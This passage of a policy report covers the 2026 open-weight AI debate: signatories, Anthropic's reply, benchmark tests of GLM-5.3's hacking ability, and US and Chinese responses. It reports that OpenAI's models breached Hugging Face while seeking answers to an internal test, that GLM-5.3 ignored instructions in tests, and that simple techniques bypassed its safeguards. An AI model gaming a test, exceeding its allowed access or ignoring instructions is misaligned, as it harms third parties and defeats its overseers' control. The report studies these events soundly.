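| July 27 | 76 | Amazon announces that it has signed; Anthropic explains its own position |
| August 2 | 235 | – |
| August 3 | More than 270 | Anthropic still absent |

OpenAI signed the letter before Google. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) reported OpenAI's support when Google was not yet on the list. *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed Google among the 50 signatories. The site published it late on the morning of July 26, when it was still the evening of July 25 in the United States.

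Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he was "very happy to support" the letter, according to Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also endorsed it and pointed out that people had downloaded the company's open Gemma models more than 300 million times. In 2023 he had signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI, a risk the letter did not mention.

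Amazon was the last of the three to sign. Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, announced the signing on July 27 but said that parts of the letter needed further definition, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, but its cloud service Bedrock has offered open-weight models since 2023, so restricting them would have shrunk its catalogue.

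The lists lagged behind the announcements. On July 28, a day after Garman's post, ComplexDiscovery found 77 names on Nvidia's copy, and Amazon was not among them. A published list can therefore show that a company had signed by a certain date, but a missing name does not show that the company had refused.

### Kinds of signatory

The table draws on the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It sorts the launch signatories by main business and gives examples of those who had joined by August 3. Some companies fit several rows, such as Nvidia, IBM and Microsoft, which also publish weights.

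| Kind | At launch | Examples of later signatories | Likely interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers of weights | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Cohere, Nous Research | Freedom to release models |
| Labs that sell mainly closed models | None | OpenAI, Google | Less government control over releases |
| Chip, computer and cloud companies | Dell, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia | AMD, Amazon, CoreWeave | More models to run |
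| Companies that use models in their products or work | Box, Mariana Minerals, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx | DoorDash, Spotify, Uber | Lower prices and more control |
| Investors and startup lobbyists | American Innovators Network, Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | ARK Invest, General Catalyst | Cheap models for the startups they fund or represent |
| Sites that host or compare models | Arena, Hugging Face | GitHub | A steady supply of models |
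| Security firms | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, Zscaler | Models that run privately and don't refuse security work |
| Makers of tools for running and adapting models locally | None | LM Studio, Ollama, Open WebUI, Unsloth | No product without published weights |
| Nonprofits | Linux Foundation, Mozilla | EleutherAI | Openness as a cause |

Security firms gave the letter's main safety argument some credibility, because their customers pay them to stop attacks. But the firms are not neutral, because they can sell services built on open models, and attacks by open models would not reduce demand for those services.

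No hobbyist organisation signed the letter. The toolmakers on the list come closest to representing hobbyists. Ollama and LM Studio let people run models on a personal computer, and Unsloth makes fine-tuning feasible on one graphics card. These companies share hobbyists' interest in weights being available, though their interests may differ on what a company can charge for tools. The letter lists startups, businesses, universities and public institutions among those who benefit from open weights, but not individuals who run models at home.

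Several groups that had defended open models on principle in 2024 were also missing from the August list, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Wikimedia Foundation and the Open Source Initiative. Stanford and Princeton were missing too. They may never have received an invitation, so their absence does not show that they had changed their minds. But companies were much more prominent among the open side's public supporters than they had been during the NTIA inquiry.

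Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that how a company makes money can help predict its position. This fits the first signatories well. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, although Microsoft resells OpenAI's models and Meta was keeping its best model closed. The prediction fails for OpenAI and Google, which signed even though they earn most of their AI income from closed models.

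That explanation could still hold if OpenAI and Google gave up almost nothing by signing. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) suggests a more specific reason for OpenAI to sign. OpenAI had recently worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol and may have feared further government control over releases. She also argues that Nvidia may need open models more as its big customers develop their own chips. These explanations are plausible, but commentators offered them after they knew who had signed. Anthropic also differed from OpenAI and Google in never having published a model's weights, but three labs are too few to show that this history explains its refusal to sign.

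### The startups' letter

On July 22, two days before the larger companies published their letter, nearly 200 startups wrote to President Trump, Howard Lutnick, Kratsios and other officials through the newly formed Little Tech Association. They asked the government not to cut off American access to Chinese open-weight models, a subject that Nvidia and its allies avoided. Y Combinator signed both letters.

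They argued mostly that a ban would raise costs for young companies, which build products on cheap Chinese models because they can't afford much use of closed ones, and would send their money to a few large labs. Suhail Doshi, founder of the startup Particle, predicted that "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die". The association's director, Harry Godfrey, asked for "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. A White House official told reporters that talk of a ban was "baseless speculation".

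Doshi's forecast is probably too gloomy. Many startups could switch to an American open model or pay more for a closed one, though some would lose the profit margin they need to stay in business. His fear that Anthropic would profit is easier to defend, because Anthropic's chief executive later accepted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition.

The Next Web called this the first time that Silicon Valley's small companies had organised against its giants. About 140 founders had organised against SB 1047 in 2024, but Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed that bill too. In 2026 the founders partly blamed two of the largest American labs for the threat. They still had large allies in Nvidia and Microsoft, which had their own reasons for wanting open models to remain available.

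### The Hugging Face breach as an argument

Both sides could use the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in their arguments. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the models were its own and had been looking for the answers to an internal test of their hacking abilities.

Advocates of open weights focused on the investigation, in which Hugging Face staff had turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours rather than the usual days, and that none of the stolen credentials in the log left the company. Hugging Face advised other organisations to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, but added that "this is not an argument against safety measures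 on hosted models".

Nvidia used the incident more forcefully. On July 27 it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with 37 companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The alliance later grew to more than 230 members, according to The Decoder. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia wrote that the breach showed defenders need open frontier models, and it asked regulators to recognise such models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

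GLM-5.2 was weaker than the best closed models of the day, so the incident supports keeping models like it available more than it supports publishing every frontier model. Closed labs can also reduce the problem by loosening restrictions for verified defenders. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users after the breach. Such access would not have kept the attack data inside Hugging Face, and a victim may not have time to apply for it during an attack.

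People who favour limits can draw a different lesson. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had not switched on its usual safeguards. Anyone who fine-tunes a published model can similarly weaken its refusals. The breach therefore gives some idea of how an equally capable open-weight model might help an attacker. It doesn't establish whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

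Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, is Chinese, so an American industry group was using a Chinese product to illustrate why America needs open models. The Next Web added that Z.ai launched the model on June 13, a day after Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline, and cited the shutdown as evidence that customers could not rely on American models.

The alliance required more of its members than the letter did. They agreed to develop and share security tools, such as a system that uses several models to find bugs and a file format that prevents downloaded weights from running hidden code. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, said it planned to publish their weights. Some of these projects already existed, so the alliance may partly be a new name for old work. Even so, working together on shared projects is stronger coordination than signing a letter. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral joined, while Nvidia's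 expanded list of partners does not include OpenAI, Google or Meta.

### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered the letter on July 27. He wrote that his company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

He mainly feared that an authoritarian government, above all China's, might build stronger models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. That danger would be the same whether or not the government published the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret. He also feared that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models themselves might have serious alignment problems, meaning they would pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thought open weights could increase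 those risks because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using open weights would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

He proposed three measures instead. The United States should refuse to sell powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop them from being smuggled there. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese labs build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release. He acknowledged that the testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate because it also has reason to fear AI-assisted biological weapons.

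Amodei agreed with the letter's signatories that open weights widen access, give customers control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He disagreed that openness "necessarily" makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years. The signatories had written only that openness "may" be one of the most important paths to safety, without using the word "necessarily". They had also argued entirely from computer security, so the two sides were partly discussing different dangers and could both be right.

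Testing open and closed models under the same rules could still favor closed ones. Suppose one of each can help someone carry out a dangerous procedure. The closed lab can tell the examiner that it monitors requests and blocks abusers. The open model's publisher can't, and a careful examiner would test the weights with the safeguards removed, so the open model might fail where the closed one passed. In June, Anthropic had proposed that the government be able to block models that failed such tests. Together, the two proposals could stop the release of some open-weight models without banning the category, much as SB 1047 would have done. Whether that is unfair depends on whether open models are in fact more dangerous, which Amodei said testing should establish.

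### Did the closed labs ask for restrictions?

Amodei's denial is compatible with the New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. A company can oppose a ban on open weights and still want sanctions on particular Chinese labs, many of which publish weights. In his post, Amodei calls for "policy interventions" against labs that distil American models at scale. Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper, so the public record does not show exactly what it had asked officials to do.

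Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on July 22 that both labs were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open-weight models "are not an argument against openness". The spokesperson said they showed instead that the country needed a national framework for evaluating models quickly, managing their risks and equipping cyber defenders. OpenAI did not explain how the framework would apply to open weights. It signed the industry letter within three days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted the United States to win with both open and proprietary models.

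The two labs' alliance was narrow in other ways. Anthropic had endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the attorney general seek penalties, while OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without those provisions. On July 28, however, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies who signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI signed the open-weights letter as a company that same week, but the letter covered a different subject.

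The evidence of coordination is better on the open side. According to The Decoder's summary of the New York Times report, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worked on a shared response to the closed labs through private messages, phone calls and video conferences. They worried that OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to go public, would persuade the White House to protect their position. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

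Techdirt (2026), a technology policy blog, made the most detailed case against Amodei's position. It argued that Anthropic opposed a ban in name while asking the government to prohibit what makes good open models possible. It also argued that if tests can find dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, action against distillation hurts cheaper competitors without improving safety. Compulsory testing, it added, might become too expensive for all but the largest companies.

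The first criticism applies to Amodei's worries about misuse but not to his worry about China's government, which would not submit a secret military model to an American test. If distillation lets China save scarce chips, stopping it could slow the development of such a model. Amodei partly answered the second criticism by praising industry proposals that would exempt less capable models made by startups and universities. But Techdirt was right that the measures would also protect Anthropic's income and that Amodei gave little evidence for his claim about attackers and defenders, though the letter's signatories also gave little evidence for theirs.

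### Measuring who agrees with whom

A small calculation can show how far these positions differ. Researchers who study coalitions often code public statements, as Garic and Leifeld did for the response to COVID-19, and then measure how often pairs of organisations agree. The table below codes five texts from July on six propositions. "Silent" means a text takes no clear position.

| Proposition | Industry letter | Nvidia's alliance | Anthropic | OpenAI, July 22 | Techdirt |
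|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The government should ban open-weight models as a category | Against | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| 2. Open weights strengthen competition | For | For | For | Silent | For |
| 3. Openness favours defenders over attackers | For | For | Against | Silent | For |
| 4. The law should require safety tests of all highly capable models | Silent | Silent | For | Silent | Against |
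| 5. The law should target abusive distillation | For | Silent | For | Silent | Against |
| 6. The United States should tighten controls on chips for China | Silent | Silent | For | Silent | Silent |

The agreement between two texts is:

agreement = (same − opposite) ÷ propositions on which both take a position

A score of 1 means complete agreement on the shared propositions, and −1 means complete disagreement. The letter and Anthropic's post both address propositions 1, 2, 3 and 5. They agree on the ban, competition and distillation, and disagree on whether openness favours defenders, so their score is (3 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5.

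| Pair | Same | Opposite | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and alliance | 3 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Letter and Anthropic | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Letter and Techdirt | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Alliance and Anthropic | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic and Techdirt | 2 | 3 | −0.2 |
| OpenAI and each of the others | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

Some of these results make sense. The letter and the alliance's founding statement agree completely where they overlap, and Anthropic and Techdirt disagree more than they agree. But it is strange that the letter is as close to Anthropic, which refused to sign it, as to Techdirt, which called its arguments "exactly correct". OpenAI's perfect score with everybody is even less informative, because its statement was so short that only one proposition counts, and that one counts only if its defence of openness is read as opposition to a ban.

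The formula leaves out any proposition that one side does not address, so the score depends on how silence is treated. If the signatories' silence on tests and chip controls were treated as opposition, their agreement with Anthropic would fall to (3 − 3) ÷ 6 = 0. If it were treated as support, the score would rise to (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. Silence probably did not mean opposition for every company. Amazon, which had signed the letter, publicly called for "rigorous testing" in September, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026).

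The choice of propositions matters as much. The score would also rise to 0.67 if researchers added two propositions on which the signatories and Anthropic agree, that open weights widen access and that they give customers control. It would fall to 0 if they removed the propositions on competition and distillation. The reading of a single sentence can change the score too. It would be a perfect 1 if a strict coder decided that the letter's hedged claim about safety took no position on attackers and defenders. Researchers therefore usually fix the propositions in advance, report how much the results depend on them, and have two people code the same texts separately.

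The formula also weights every proposition equally, whereas the advocacy coalition framework gives most weight to beliefs about what the main problem is. The signatories feared that a few companies would control advanced AI, while Amodei feared that an authoritarian government would build the strongest models. Adding both fears to the table would not change the score, because neither side addressed the other's fear.

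## GLM-5.3 and the measures of autumn 2026

On August 14, 2026, three weeks after the industry letter, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that became a test case for the argument over attackers and defenders. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

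Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported the scores that Z.ai published that day. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, well behind Mythos 5's 78.0%.

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, which was only two months old and which Hugging Face's staff had used to investigate the July breach. The company says on the model's Hugging Face page that all the improvement came from further training, during which "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". If such training uses little computation compared with the original run, it can fail to trigger the computation thresholds in European, Californian and New York law.

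### How long defenders have to prepare

When a closed model gains a new hacking skill, defenders have time to repair their systems until an open model catches up. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated this lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test.

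The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded novice to ones for a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The testers paired each open model with the closed model that performed most like it, then compared their costs on the tasks both solved on every attempt.

| Open model | Closed model with similar results | Lag | Cost per task, open | Cost per task, closed |
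|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 | $12.50 |

The second kind was a simulated attack on a company network. The main one had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model that was already behind the frontier seven months earlier. The institute gave these results less weight because it had few simulated networks and nobody was defending them.

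The British institute had not yet tested GLM-5.3. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks it first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This doesn't show that the lag had grown, because the institute and Epoch AI used different tests. Closed models had also made an unusually large jump in April with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the institute had warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat it.

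In 2024, NTIA suggested using the best closed models as an early warning of what open ones would soon do. Anthropic's Mythos Preview gave some defenders that warning. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access through a programme called Project Glasswing, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The flaws still had to be repaired, but these organisations had a head start of about four months. Federal officials made less use of the warning. Ten days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, they presented a review framework that exempted open models, though a Chinese company was unlikely to have submitted its model to them anyway.

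### What the tests of GLM-5.3 found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17 and judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking to date. CAISI gave it about 9.8 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), a Japanese news report on a later test.

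ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each based on a known flaw in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model submits attack code, and a scoring tool runs it to see what it achieves. A model earns all 16 points for a task if its code would let an attacker run any instructions.

CAISI gave the model three attempts at each task and counted the best. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which published its results on October 30, allowed one attempt and got an average of 8.34. Much of the difference could come from the number of attempts. A model with a 50% chance of success on one attempt has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three (1 − 0.5³). Counting the best attempt is arguably more realistic, because an attacker can retry as often as their budget allows.

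The Japanese testers nearly reached the opposite conclusion. In their first run, GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. They then found in the logs that the model had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. After they changed three settings in the software that passed information to the model, it submitted work on every task and its score rose more than thirteenfold. They could not tell which setting mattered most.

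| Model | Average score (of 16) | Tasks that reached the highest of five levels | Tasks that reached the third level or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

The comparison with Opus 4.8 is less reliable than the comparison between the two GLM models, because the testers reran only the GLM models with the new settings. Running all 41 tasks with GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679, or about $17 each.

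According to 日本時事新聞, the institute also warned against reading too much into the scores. The testers ran V8 without the other protections of a real browser. The flaws were already public, so the model may have seen solutions in training, and the test did not measure whether it could find new flaws. But the failed first run illustrates the institute's further point that a low score does not prove that an open-weight model lacks an ability, because users can change its tools and instructions.

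Two other tests came closer to real attacks. The security research firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

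Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 against current browsers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the "patch gap", the time between when a developer publishes a security fix and when users receive it. Anyone who reads the fix can work out what was wrong. The model used such fixes to compromise all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Visiting a malicious web page was enough to expose files on the visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took 12 to 48 hours. Firefox now ships updates every week, which still leaves enough time for such an attack.

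The Firefox result has limits too. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments before attacks became that cheap, and a similar effort against Chrome failed. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also needed a second, unpublished vulnerability. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27.

### Anthropic's test and its interest

Anthropic published its analysis on September 29. Fasano and colleagues agreed that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could, but concentrated on its safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques defeated the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the hacking ability available to criminals, and that defenders could also benefit from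 it.

Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, and its chief executive had just proposed compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model. A finding that a cheaper rival is dangerous therefore helps both its sales and its case for testing. Readers don't have to take Anthropic's account of the model's ability on trust, because CAISI had published a similar judgement twelve days earlier, and Epoch AI and the Japanese institute later supported it with their own experiments. The comparison of safeguards is more open to bias, since Anthropic chose the techniques and tested its own product. Even so, Epoch AI reported that no provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, interfered with its work on browsers.

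Anthropic drew too sharp a contrast between GLM-5.3 and "other frontier models". CAISI reported that British and American testers had found in July that Kimi K3's safeguards also did not prevent it from attempting to develop attacks. Better safeguards would have had only a limited effect, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are, as CAISI noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2. Anthropic's percentages therefore measure how easily someone who makes little effort can misuse the model.

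### Did the release add danger?

GLM-5.3 is the clearest case so far of an open-weight model that passes the three comparisons NTIA set out in 2024. The first is with closed models. The strongest closed models for hacking were available only to organisations that registered with OpenAI or Anthropic, and GLM-5.3 outscored the more widely available Opus 4.8. The second is with other technology. Ament and colleagues write that attacks through the patch gap used to require a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model. The third is with weights already in circulation. The best evidence for this one is that GLM-5.3 reached the top level of ExploitBench on eight tasks, while GLM-5.2 reached it on none.

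This evidence concerns what GLM-5.3 can do, not the harm it has caused. Defenders can also use it to scan code for the same flaws, and Ament and colleagues expressly made no claim about whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. The best-known attack of the autumn involved a different model. Over a few days in late September and early October, someone used a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. The attacker may have used the DeepSeek model through an online service, in which case publishing its weights made no difference. Either way, the attacker broke in without using the best open model available.

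NTIA's baseline also changed again within weeks, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. Ament and colleagues had noted that early results suggested Kimi K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. Anyone who assessed GLM-5.3 after that date would find a smaller marginal risk, even though the model itself had not changed.

### Washington's response

In 2025, officials dropped a plan for a security advisory about Chinese labs. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation jointly issued one. The House committees investigating Chinese models drew on it for their report. Advisories are not binding, but they can change what a company's security staff recommend.

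The federal civilian ban on DeepSeek goes further because agencies must comply, but it covers only one developer and only the government's own use. It does not apply to Z.ai, whose model had the most alarming test results, or to private companies that run DeepSeek's weights on their own machines.

Diplomacy is one possible reason the steps were so limited. Xi Jinping was due to visit the United States in September, and an advisory offends Beijing less than the sanctions Scott Bessent had threatened in July. Two other explanations also fit the timing. The companies that had signed the industry letter opposed restrictions, and recalling weights would have been a technical problem even without a summit.

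Congress had more freedom to criticise China. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report after a seven-month investigation. They had requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor, and had also received classified briefings. They reached five findings:

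- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track
- companies choose them for cost, ease of adaptation and near-frontier performance, and no American open model competes at that price
- much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models
- publishing weights is a deliberate Chinese strategy to make the world dependent, and developers have begun to charge for that dependence
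- the risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave

The chairmen compared the models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argued that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

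The comparison works well for hidden use and less well for dependence. China's government cannot switch off a model that a company has already downloaded, but it or the developer can withhold the next version, or the right to use it on the same terms. That would hurt a company that needs to keep up with its competitors, though less than losing a phone network would. Companies that use Chinese models through a Chinese developer's own service are more exposed.

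The chairmen also wrote that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to lag six months behind in areas such as hacking. They cited an American developer, evidently Anthropic, which had said that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, five months after that model's debut. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag, six to seven months across several hacking tests, gives the claim less support. Within two months, a company's test of a rival's product had become part of a congressional case for action against Chinese developers.

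The committees grouped their recommendations under five aims. None of these aims is to ban open weights.

| Aim of the recommendations | What it could do about a model like GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| Build an American alternative | Draw businesses away from Chinese models, but not attackers |
| Know what is running | Help organisations find the copies in their own systems |
| Share threat information and strengthen defences | Reduce the harm an attacker can do with any model |
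| Impose costs on illicit extraction | Slow later models, if distillation matters as much as the committees think |
| Set durable rules and work with allies | Make it harder to avoid one country's rules by moving to another |

The third aim takes up about five of the eleven pages of detailed recommendations, more than any other. A columnist in Lawfare, a national security publication, had argued for the same priority in July, before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The columnist called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to focus on securing their own and private systems. Both supporters of open weights and people who think GLM-5.3 should never have been released can accept most of that programme.

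These recommendations have no legal force. A bill to promote American open models shares the committees' first aim, but it is also only a proposal. A proposed disclosure rule could serve the second aim. If companies had to say which models their products contain, customers could avoid Chinese ones without any limit on downloads. However, criminals would ignore such a rule, and honest companies would bear the cost of complying with it.

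### What the Entity List can do

Z.ai's placement on the Entity List did not cut off American access to its models, although an Axios source had expected such listings to do so for Chinese labs. The Commerce Department listed the company, also known as Zhipu, in January 2025. Nineteen months later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence on Hugging Face, an American website. In between, Nvidia used GLM-5.2 in its own campaign for open models.

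The list covers what people send to a company, but not what they download from it. A listing by itself does not forbid Americans to buy the company's services. It also cannot make anyone delete a copy of a model, and it has no effect on a criminal in a third country.

A listing can still make the next model harder to train by limiting the developer's access to chips. Nobody knows how much better GLM-5.3 would have been without the listing, but it improved through further training of an existing base model, which suggests that a lab short of chips can still make progress. A listing can also deter cautious customers. The House committees cited Zhipu's listing against it and devoted an annex to the company's alleged links with the Chinese military's cyber force. Full financial sanctions, which forbid most dealings with a company, would have a stronger effect on businesses but would not remove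 existing copies of the model.

### Why Z.ai waited two weeks

Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and delayed publishing the weights. It said it was adding protections in the meantime, including training the model to reject malicious tasks and systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, said this was the first time to their knowledge that a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason to delay publishing weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

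The two-week delay resembled OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, which took nine months for a much less capable model. It was also much shorter than the four to seven months that British testers regarded as defenders' time to prepare. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their strongest hacking models. It also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on August 17 about open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier. OpenAI had signed the industry letter less than a month before.

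Safety is a believable reason for the delay. Z.ai had helped write the risk framework by Tse and colleagues, so it knew that any precautions had to come before release. But it could not apply two of the protections it described, screening and monitoring, once other people ran the weights on their own machines.

The delay was also good publicity, because a warning that a model is almost too capable to publish advertises the model. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported that Z.ai used the same announcement to launch OpenVuln, a service that scans code for vulnerabilities with GLM-5.3. KrASIA reported that Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie described the model as "ready for cyber defense", and that it ranked second only to Anthropic's Fable 5 on an independent test of difficult software projects. Results like that gave Z.ai a strong commercial reason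 to release the model to developers. Z.ai probably delayed the release out of concern for safety, and kept the delay to two weeks because it wanted to win users.

### Moonshot and Alibaba

Moonshot took a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on October 23. The Next Web reported that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, and that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That was still far above the previous model's 33%. The removal reduced the improvement between the two models by about a sixth (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points).

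A company that cared only about its scores would not have made this change. The sacrifice was modest, though, and Moonshot had other reasons to look responsible. The White House had accused it of theft in July and threatened sanctions, and Moonshot wanted American cloud companies to host its models and share the revenue. Most customers pay for coding and office work, so Moonshot may have lost few sales by scoring lower on attacks. Safety and profit both favoured the change, so the test scores cannot show which one motivated it. State strategy explains little unless officials in Beijing asked for the change, and there is no public evidence that they did.

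In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not release the weights, Bloomberg reported. This choice is the easiest to explain by profit, because Alibaba runs a large cloud business and can charge for every request to a closed model. Meta and OpenAI had also kept their best models closed while publishing others, and neither needed government encouragement to do so.

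### What Beijing wants

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner see a single plan behind these decisions. They cite an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". In their account, state funds and subsidised computing let developers give models away at a loss until foreign users depend on them, and the new licences that charge large customers are the next stage.

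The State Council's instruction is good evidence that the Chinese government supports open release. The rest of the account is harder to establish. Companies everywhere offer cheap products to win customers and charge more later, and Chinese licence terms changed in several different directions in 2026. Z.ai published its most capable model under a licence that lets anyone sell access to it without paying Z.ai. A coordinated plan to start charging would probably have produced more uniform terms.

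The committees also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Such a limit could serve Beijing's supposed plan by making dependence more harmful to foreign companies, but it could equally defeat the plan by giving them a reason to switch to American open models before they became dependent. Chinese officials may simply face the same conflict as American ones, between spreading their country's models and keeping the strongest from rivals.

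If Beijing did impose a limit, the first sign would be a leading developer that stopped publishing its best weights with no commercial reason to do so. Alibaba's decision to withhold the Qwen4-Max weights is not such a sign, because it had an obvious commercial reason. Anyone in the world could download the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights from November 4, which is evidence that no general restriction was in force by then.

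## What predicted changes in release policy

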